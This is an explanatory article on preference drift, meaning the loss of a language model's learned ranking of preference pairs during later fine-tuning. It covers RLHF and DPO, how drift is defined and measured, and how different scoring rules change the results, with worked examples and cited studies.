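# Preference drift in language models during continual fine-tuning: what it is and how it is measured

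## Preference pairs, alignment training and repeated fine-tuning

Preference drift is the weakening of a language model's learned preference for some responses over others during further training. In this literature, a model "prefers" a response when it gives that response a higher score, usually a higher probability, than the alternative. The word does not imply that the model wants anything. Developers train chat models in stages, first on a very large body of text, then on example answers and human judgements meant to make them helpful and safe, and often later on material for a particular use, such as legal documents or medical questions. This later training can weaken the preferences the model learned from the human judgements.

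### Probabilities and pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it and running the model again. The same probabilities also give a score to a response that somebody else wrote: one feeds the response in, reads off the probability of each of its tokens in turn and multiplies them. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens,

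$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.08 and a log-probability of about −2.5. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response. Anyone with access to these numbers can therefore compare two fixed responses to the same prompt without generating any text.

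A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response that somebody judged worse than the chosen one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests practising once and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember. If a labeller prefers the warmer reply, it becomes the chosen response and the blunt one becomes the rejected response.

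Lambert points out in his chapter on preference data that a "chosen" response is only better than the alternative, so both responses in a pair may be correct or both may be faulty. Developers can create some pairs without a human judge. For example, if a prompt asks for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a developer can use a poem written under that rule as the chosen response and one written without it as the rejected response.

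Human raters often disagree about which response is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most public datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict, so this disagreement isn't visible. When only the aggregated verdict is published, a pair that split the raters almost evenly looks the same as a unanimous one.

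To learn from such verdicts, developers need an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that each response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

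If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book lists what this model leaves out. People's preferences shift with context and framing, they have many dimensions that the reward reduces to one number, and they can be circular on complicated questions. No assignment of rewards can reproduce the choices of a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

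### Training a model on preferences

After pretraining, its first training on general text, a language model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B is given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues with unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn such a model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and, most recently, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

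Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example responses. Each training prompt has one target response, and training minimises a loss equal to the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by their labellers. SFT includes no examples of responses to avoid. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning several pretrained models on chosen responses alone did not significantly improve the models' ability to rank chosen responses above rejected ones. They did not find this surprising, since such data contain no information about the relative quality of the two.

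A reward model supplies that information. It is a copy of the language model, usually the one that SFT produced, with the output layer replaced so that it gives a single number for a prompt and a response. Its loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Minimising this loss fits the Bradley-Terry model to the labels. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To test whether the result depended on who did the labelling, they trained reward models on rankings from four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth. These models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers whose rankings they were trained on. The labellers agreed with one another not much more often than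 that.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a judge. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective has a second part:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

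The subtracted term is KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF with this penalty worked well for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size from which it was trained, in 85% of comparisons.

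### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They begin from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

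$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

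$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives response $y$ divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. The loss subtracts $s(y_l)$, for the rejected response, from $s(y_w)$, for the chosen one. The difference measures how much the gap in log-probability between the two responses has widened since training began. Multiplied by $\beta$ and passed through $\sigma$, it becomes the probability that the Bradley-Terry model would assign to the labeller's choice. The negative logarithm makes the loss large where that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs. Each training step pushes the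 chosen response up relative to the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the model's implied rewards still put in the wrong order.

An example with invented numbers shows the role of the reference model. Suppose it gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −36, a gap of −4, so it ranks them wrongly. The model in training starts as a copy, so both fractions in the loss equal 1 and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −39 and −37. The gap has risen by 2, to −2, and with $\beta = 0.3$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6)$, about 0.44. The loss has fallen by more than a third, yet the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. This can happen because the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, not whether the model ranks the pair correctly.

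The strength parameter $\beta$ governs how closely the result stays tied to the reference model. DPO contains no explicit penalty term; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive what perfect training would produce. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, then

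$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If three in four raters prefer the chosen response, the last factor is 3 when $\beta$ is 1, about 39 when $\beta$ is 0.3 and about 59,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The labels can therefore override the reference model's ranking when $\beta$ is small, but they leave it mostly in place when $\beta$ is large. The formula describes an ideal, and the same researchers found that real models trained with DPO or RLHF fall far short of it.

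Many of these experiments do not update the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. The trained matrices, called an adapter, are small enough to save after every stage. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026), the adapter held about 1% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

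### Training the same model again

Continual fine-tuning trains a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The stages may use different data and different losses. Bhandari and colleagues, for instance, ran DPO on one set of preferences and then on another. The second stage loaded the adapter from the first and used the resulting model as its reference. The reference model therefore changes between stages. In the second stage, it keeps the model close to the result of the first, but only through the new preference pairs, because the old ones are no longer in the loss. A later stage of plain SFT has no reference model in its loss.

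Developers retrain deployed models mostly for practical reasons. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that facts and usage change after pretraining ends, that privacy rules keep much specialised data out of the original corpus, and that repeating pretraining for each update costs too much. Many openly available models therefore go through SFT on small datasets from a single field. Developers also collect preference judgements about helpfulness, safety or honesty at different times and under different instructions, and want to add a new objective without starting over.

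A known risk of repeated fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned in earlier stages. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the standard explanation, which is that fitting the model to new data changes some weights that were needed for earlier tasks. In the experiments of *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), two models were fine-tuned on a series of tasks, and both improved in domain knowledge but declined in reasoning and reading comprehension.

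The term "catastrophic forgetting" often overstates the damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tabulates earlier findings, in which losses on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, range from roughly 2% when SFT and DPO are applied in sequence to roughly 10% in a study of continual fine-tuning. The table also includes Kotha and colleagues (2024), who concluded that fine-tuning skews how a model implicitly infers which task it faces, rather than erasing the underlying skill. Later training can even improve performance on earlier tasks, which researchers call backward transfer.

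Preference training can itself cause forgetting. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. That remedy requires the earlier data, and teams that adapt a model often don't have the preference data it was trained on. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

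New comparisons are also expensive. Each prompt needs a second response and a judgment between the two, preferably on outputs from the current model or a closely related one, because data from unrelated models train it less well. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as a small one. SFT needs only inputs with their targets. Hu and colleagues give the examples of a plain-language question with the database query that answers it, and an article with its summary. Someone adapting a model to write database queries has no reason to collect worse queries and label them as rejected. The later training data therefore usually contain no preference comparisons, and the SFT loss raises the probability of the targets without any term for how the model ranks the earlier pairs.

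## What preference drift means

Preference drift is the measured difference between how a model ranks earlier preference pairs before and after later fine-tuning. Researchers do not seem to have settled on a formula under that name, so the working definition below combines measures they already publish.

### The formula

Take a set $D$ of $M$ held-out pairs, which are preference pairs that no training stage has used and that stay the same at every measurement. A scoring rule $s$ turns a model's probabilities into one number per response. The total log-probability is one such rule, and the log-ratio inside the DPO loss is another. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the chosen response gets the higher score:

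$$A_s(\pi; D) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s_\pi(x_j, y_w^{(j)}) > s_\pi(x_j, y_l^{(j)})\,\big]$$

Each pair adds 1 to the sum if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Drift after training stage $t$ is

$$\mathrm{drift}_t = A_s(\pi_0; D) - A_s(\pi_t; D)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model after that stage and $\pi_0$ is the baseline checkpoint, an earlier saved version of the same model. A positive value means accuracy has fallen.

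Suppose a model ranks 620 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly when its preference training ends. After its developers fine-tune it on legal documents, it ranks 590 of the same pairs correctly. Accuracy has fallen from 62.0% to 59.0%, a drift of 3.0 percentage points. Whether that is a large drift depends on how much accuracy the preference training had added. If the model ranked 580 pairs correctly before preference training, it gained 4.0 points and has now lost three quarters of that gain.

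The closest published formula comes from *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026). The paper computes preference accuracy on held-out pairs from total log-probabilities, as above, and defines "alignment gain" as the accuracy after DPO minus the accuracy of the model that DPO started from. Drift is instead the accuracy at the end of preference training minus the accuracy after later fine-tuning. Training on different subsets of preference data produced gains such as 2.26, 3.33 and 4.02 points. A later fall of 3.0 points would have cancelled most or all of each of these gains.

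The survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues gives two similar measures that continual learning researchers use for ordinary tasks. Backward transfer is the final accuracy on an earlier task minus the accuracy right after the model learned that task. The forgetting rate is the best accuracy the model reached on the task before the end of training minus the final accuracy. Both are averaged over all earlier tasks. If a single set of preference pairs replaces the tasks, drift measured from the end of preference training is backward transfer with the sign reversed, and drift measured from the best checkpoint is the forgetting rate.

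### Four choices behind every figure

The formula needs a set of pairs, a scoring rule, a baseline checkpoint and an adaptation step, which is the training between the two measurements. Changing any one of them can change the result, sometimes including its sign.

Bhandari and colleagues' sequential DPO experiments show that measured drift depends on the choice of preference pairs. They trained a model first on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with separate comparisons for each. During the second stage, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4% on the harmlessness pairs and rose from 38.1% to 57.8% on the helpfulness pairs. Drift, measured as the drop in accuracy, is therefore 5.6 points on the first set and −19.7 on the second. Averaging the two would give about −7 and hide the loss of harmlessness.

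Those accuracies come from a scoring rule that counts a pair of responses as correct if the gap between them is wider than it was in the original model. Under this rule, the first stage of DPO raised accuracy on the trained objective by 16.0 to 45.6 points, depending on the dataset. Kim and colleagues used plain log-probabilities and measured gains roughly a tenth of the largest of these. The two groups also used different data, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole difference. Even so, a 3-point fall that would be minor in the first set of experiments would erase nearly all of the gain in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

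The choice of baseline matters just as much. Bhandari and colleagues also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs was 50.0% for the original model, 67.3% after helpfulness training and 57.4% after harmlessness training. Drift is therefore 9.9 points if measured from the end of helpfulness training, but −7.4 points if measured from the original model, which looks like an improvement. Both figures are correct, but only the 9.9 measures how harmlessness training changed the result of helpfulness training. The forgetting rate uses the best checkpoint as its baseline, which tends to overstate drift because the best of several checkpoints usually owes part of its lead to luck on the particular pairs.

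Describing the adaptation step as "fine-tuned on medical data" leaves out the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps and whether all the weights changed or only an adapter. These settings can strongly affect how well a model keeps its skills. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that when settings were chosen for both retention and performance on the new task, SFT lost far less of a model's earlier ability than previous work had reported. Settings chosen only for performance on the new task could cause severe forgetting. If preference accuracy behaves the same way, two teams could fine-tune the same model on the same documents and report very different drift.

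Readers can learn very little from the statement "preference drift was 3 points." A usable statement would be that accuracy on 1,000 named held-out pairs, scored by total log-probability, fell by 3.0 points between the checkpoint after DPO and the checkpoint after two passes of SFT on a given set of legal documents. It would also include the learning rate.

Under the working definition, a fall in accuracy counts as drift whether or not the training data pushed toward it. Some people would use the word more narrowly. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Will AI systems drift into misalignment* argues that if developers reward a model for completing tasks and it starts to behave badly, that isn't drift, because they trained it on a goal other than alignment and unsurprisingly got a model that isn't aligned. With the broader definition, researchers can measure drift before they know the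 cause and then compare different causes on the same scale, but they cannot use the number alone to support a claim about cause.

### Other things that people call drift

The phrase "preference drift" already has a different meaning in the literature. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses it for change over time in what people prefer. Its plain-language summary gives the example of a question about how good language models are at mathematics, where an answer that was right in 2020 could be wrong in 2025.

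Standard DPO treats such changes as noise in the labels. Son and colleagues instead make the Bradley-Terry reward depend on time, writing it as $r(x,y,t)$, and give older comparisons less weight in the DPO loss. A comparison made at time $t$ gets the weight $\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With 100 past time steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest comparison gets full weight and one from halfway through gets about 8%. In one experiment, they gradually shifted the labels on survey questions about global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. They then tested the models on the labels of the final time step, using prompts that were not in the training data. Standard DPO was about 55% accurate, and the weighted version was more than 60% accurate.

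The two meanings give different results for a model that nobody retrains. If people change their minds, the model's accuracy on newly labelled pairs falls, and Son and colleagues would call the cause preference drift. Under the working definition, the model's drift is zero because neither the model nor the held-out pairs have changed.

Other researchers study how models respond to prompts. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances models express during post-training on topics such as family values. Preference accuracy may not reflect a change in stance. In the preference datasets HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected responses to most prompts take nearly the same stance, so a model could rank them as before even if the stances it expresses had changed.

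"Alignment drift" usually refers to changes in safety behaviour, or in a wider range of behaviours as in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) tests which of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts the model refuses after further training. In such a test, the model writes an answer and the evaluator checks whether it is a refusal, with no rejected response or ranking involved.

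Drift can also mean how far a model's probabilities have moved. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this as the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and reports changes in benchmark accuracy separately. Separate reporting is sensible because the distance a model moves is a poor guide to how much ability it loses. *SoFT* (2026) reports that one training method moved a 7-billion-parameter model far from its starting point yet preserved many of its earlier successes, more than another method that moved it less.

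Loss of knowledge or skill is distinct from preference drift, although the two may happen at the same time. Kim and colleagues measure this loss by taking a model's average score on general benchmarks before preference training and subtracting its average afterwards. To see which preference data causes the loss, they grouped training pairs roughly by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two responses. Training on the group with the weakest leanings produced an alignment gain of 3.33 points, as did training on a group with stronger leanings, but general ability fell by 0.08 points in the first case and 0.84 in the second. Neither quantity can substitute for the other, so an evaluation that covers only benchmarks of knowledge and skill does not measure preference drift.

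A model may also rank pairs badly in a field that its preference training never covered. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) examines whether preference training carries over to a new domain. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs about everyday advice correctly but only 55% of pairs about medicine. This 15-point gap is a difference between two sets of pairs for the same model. Drift is measured by comparing two versions of a model on the same pairs, so if further training leaves the model at 55% on the medical pairs, its drift on them is zero.

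### Hard cases

An average can stay the same while many of the individual results change. In the example of the 1,000 pairs, if 150 of the 620 correct rankings become wrong and 150 of the 380 wrong ones become right, accuracy stays at 62.0% and drift is zero, although 30% of the pairs have flipped (changed ranking). *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a small case of this with mathematics problems. Out of 128 problems, one model could no longer solve 10 that it could solve before training, but could solve 7 that it previously couldn't, so 17 results changed for a net loss of 3.

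Zero is an acceptable answer if the question is about the overall rate of agreement with the labels, but it does not show that the earlier preferences are intact. If the 150 lost pairs concern dangerous requests and the 150 gained pairs concern tone, most people would say that the model has got worse. Measuring drift separately for each subject would reveal this, but detecting losses and gains that cancel out within a subject requires counting the flips.

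A baseline accuracy near 50% can also make low drift look like good retention. Guessing gets half of all two-way choices right, so a model that starts at 51% has almost no learned preference to lose. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* compares three ways of training a model on a series of tasks. One of them, which stores new material in a separate memory, showed little drift but ended with a cumulative accuracy of 56.9%, against 65.8% and 69.0% for two versions of LoRA. The method had never reached a positive margin on many test items, and the paper does not count low drift as retention when acquisition is weak. The same problem arises with preference pairs, and the remedy is to report the baseline accuracy next to every drift figure.

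Even then, 50% can mean different things. A model that always scores the shorter response higher will also get about half the pairs right if the chosen response is the shorter one in half of them. Further training could remove that bias without changing the accuracy. In the experiments of Bhandari and colleagues, the original model scores 50% by construction, because their scoring rule compares each model with the original and gives half credit for ties, and the original ties with itself on every pair. (Under the strict inequality in the formula above, it would score zero.) This 50% therefore doesn't show how many pairs the original model ranks correctly. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs to 38.1%, which means that the gap had narrowed or reversed on most of them.

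The formula also treats every label as equally certain, although human raters often disagree. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, a model that ranks the pair as labelled agrees with a randomly picked rater with probability $\alpha$, and with probability $1-\alpha$ after a flip. The flip lowers expected agreement by $2\alpha - 1$. This is 100 percentage points on a unanimous pair but only 10 on a pair where raters split 55 to 45, yet the formula counts each flip as one pair out of $M$.

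Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences between people. In the survey questions that Son and colleagues used, the preferred answer depends on the country. Chen, Sun and colleagues doubt that one preference model averaged over the whole world is adequate when values differ across cultures. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes a method that deliberately trains on conflicting preferences about the same scenario. For such pairs, no single ranking is correct for everyone, and a flip may move the model closer to one group and further from another. Researchers can fairly report this as movement away from the recorded labels, but not as a decline in quality. Few public datasets include individual votes, but with those that do, researchers can limit $D$ to pairs with a clear majority or report the contested pairs separately.

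The definition works least well when people change their minds and the developers update the model to match. Suppose raters reverse their verdict on 200 of the 1,000 held-out pairs. Before the update, the model ranked 150 of those 200 according to the old labels. Afterwards it ranks 150 of them according to the new labels, and its other rankings stay the same. By the old labels, the model goes from 620 correct pairs to 520, so the change its developers intended is measured as 10.0 points of drift. By the new labels, it goes from 520 to 620, and drift is −10.0 points.

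Chen, Sun and colleagues regard this as the normal condition of continual alignment, their term for keeping a deployed model in line with human preferences over repeated updates. They write that the target moves because ideas of desirable behaviour change and are sometimes contested. Their loss has one term for current preferences and another, weighted by $\lambda$, for staying close to earlier aligned behaviour. Choosing $\lambda$ partly means choosing which values to keep. They also criticise existing work for conflating two problems. In alignment forgetting, a model stops following a norm it used to follow. In alignment conflict, two norms both apply, but following one means violating the other. Most current methods address only forgetting, and Chen, Sun and colleagues found no dedicated benchmark that includes conflicts between norms.

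Preference drift doesn't separate these problems either. In the example of the reversed verdicts, the 10.0 points correctly measure distance from the old labels, but it would be a mistake to call them damage. Someone who suspects that opinion has changed can have people judge the pairs again and score both checkpoints on the new labels. Scoring only the new checkpoint would mix the change in the model with the change in the raters. The relabelled set is a new $D$, so its drift figures start a new series. If new judgements are too expensive, the result should at least include the date of the labels.

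Finally, accuracy can rise after later training, which makes drift negative. UltraFeedback has separate ratings for honesty and for following instructions, and Bhandari and colleagues trained on these in both orders. Training on honesty second raised accuracy on the instruction-following pairs from 85.1% to 87.8%, a drift of −2.7 points. In the opposite order, accuracy on the honesty pairs rose by 1.7 points. The two objectives overlap a great deal, since instruction-following training alone brought accuracy on the honesty pairs to 84.3%. "Negative drift" is a clumsy name for an improvement, and the established term is backward transfer, but the formula should still allow negative values. Replacing them with zero would bias averages over several datasets or training runs upwards, because it would remove chance gains but keep chance losses. A negative value is a reason to check that the held-out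 pairs were kept out of the later training data. If those data contain some of the chosen responses, SFT directly raises the probability of those responses, and accuracy can rise without any improvement on unseen pairs.

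## How a model's preference between two responses is scored

Researchers mostly use one of three scoring rules to calculate preference accuracy. All three start from the same log-probabilities, but they can give different answers about which response a model favours and whether further training has changed that preference.

### Three scoring rules

Ranking accuracy takes the log-probability of the whole response as its score:

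$$s_{\text{rank}}(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A pair counts as correct if the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider this more important in practice than a comparison with a reference model, because software generates text by sampling from these probabilities. However, the score is biased toward shorter responses, since each additional token can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and the chosen response in preference datasets is usually the longer one.

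Length-normalised accuracy divides by the number of tokens:

$$s_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The length-normalised score is the mean log-probability per token, so a long response does not score lower merely because it is long. But this average has no direct link to what a model writes, and Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities. A model may score the chosen response higher on this measure and still be far more likely to write the rejected one.

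Reference-relative accuracy compares the model with a frozen reference model:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio inside the DPO loss, which compares the response's probability under the model with its probability under the reference model. A pair counts as right if the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. This can happen even if the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model.

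Suppose a chosen response has 40 tokens and a rejected one has 20. The reference model assigns them log-probabilities of −66 and −38, respectively. The baseline checkpoint, taken after preference training, assigns −60 and −36. After fine-tuning on other data, the model assigns −64 and −30. The table lists the chosen response's score first.

| Scoring rule | Baseline checkpoint | After fine-tuning |
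|---|---|---|
| Ranking | −60 against −36: wrong | −64 against −30: wrong |
| Length-normalised | −1.5 against −1.8: right | −1.6 against −1.5: wrong |
| Reference-relative | +6 against +2: right | +2 against +8: wrong |

The pair is wrong both times under ranking accuracy, so it shows no drift, but it flips from right to wrong under the other two rules. If every held-out pair behaved like this one, drift would be zero under ranking accuracy and 100 points under the others. The extra 20 tokens already put the chosen response far behind at the baseline, so ranking accuracy does not change when it falls further behind.

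Length can also distort the reference-relative score. Suppose the fine-tuning had instead lowered the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.25, because the model had moved toward the style of legal documents. The totals would be −70 and −41. The length-normalised scores would be −1.75 and −2.05, as far apart as before, so the pair would stay right by that measure. The reference-relative scores would be −4 and −3, so the pair would flip to wrong, only because the chosen response has more tokens and therefore lost more log-probability in total.

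*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, avoids this problem by dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens, on the grounds that a summed margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) grows with length and so partly reflects length rather than quality. In the example this gives −0.10 and −0.15, and the pair is still ranked correctly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) normalises for the same reason in its DPO training of Qwen3.5-4B, because the model could otherwise have got 447 of the training pairs right on length alone.

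Papers also treat ties differently. Chen and colleagues count equal scores as right, whereas Bhandari and colleagues give half credit. Exact ties between total log-probabilities are rare, so the choice matters mainly when the reference model is scored relative to itself. Every pair then ties, so its accuracy would be 100% if ties count as right and 50% if they get half credit.

### Ranking accuracy in the models of 2024

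Chen and colleagues measured the first two kinds of accuracy on more than a dozen openly available models, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to 7-billion-parameter chat models such as Llama 2 Chat, Gemma IT, Zephyr and Tülu 2. All are old by the standards of 2026, so their scores are best read as historical results.

The survey covered six datasets, with a random sample of 1,000 examples from each one that was large enough. The table shows the lowest and highest score of any model on four of them. Crowdworkers judged the HH-RLHF pairs, which here concern helpfulness. In Stanford Human Preferences, the chosen response is a Reddit comment that got more votes than another despite being posted later. Several people voted on each AlpacaFarm pair, and Synthetic Instruct is machine-generated.

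| Dataset | Ranking accuracy | Length-normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test pairs | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation pairs | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |

Apart from the synthetic dataset, nearly every figure is below 60%, including those for models trained with DPO or RLHF. Four such models scored 40–42% on AlpacaFarm by total log-probability and 53–54% after length normalisation, compared with 50% for guessing.

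Scores on the remaining two datasets, UltraFeedback and StackExchange Preferences, look worse than they are because each prompt has more than two responses, and Chen and colleagues counted an example as right only if the model ranked all the responses correctly. On UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time (1 in 24). The models scored 1.2–1.8% by total log-probability and 2.1–3.5% with normalisation.

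On the HH-RLHF test pairs, total log-probability probably measures mainly which response is shorter, so a score under 50% does not mean that these models favour bad answers. Much of the shortfall disappears when each response's log-probability is divided by its length. The models also barely differ. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, scores 46.0%, and Llama 2 7B Chat, a chat model that went through RLHF, scores 46.2%.

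### Idealised accuracy and the gap

Even perfect preference training can leave some of the reference model's wrong rankings in place. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues applied their formula for a perfectly trained model to every pair and counted the correct rankings. If a share $\alpha_j$ of raters prefers the chosen response in pair $j$, the idealised ranking accuracy is

$$\mathcal{R}^* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^{(j)} \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^{(j)} \mid x_j)}\left(\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\right)^{1/\beta} > 1\right]$$

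If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher than for the preferred response by $c$, the ideal model ranks the pair correctly when $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ exceeds $c$.

In the 40-token example, $c$ is 28. If three in four raters prefer the chosen response, the logarithm is 1.1, so $\beta$ would have to be below 0.039 for the ideal model to rank this pair correctly. At the common setting of 0.1, the ideal model still ranks it wrongly.

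*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proves a similar threshold for a wider family of losses that train on ranked lists. In the ideal solution, the implicit rewards follow the true order for any $\beta$, but the probabilities are guaranteed to follow it only if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference model's errors. A perfectly trained model can therefore have perfect reference-relative accuracy but poor ranking accuracy.

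Chen and colleagues computed the ideal on AlpacaFarm because it includes the individual votes. They did not know every developer's $\beta$, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result. Four preference-tuned models fell short of the ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. The smallest gap was for Gemma 7B IT with length normalisation. The other three models fell short by 44 points with normalisation and by 57 to 59 without it.

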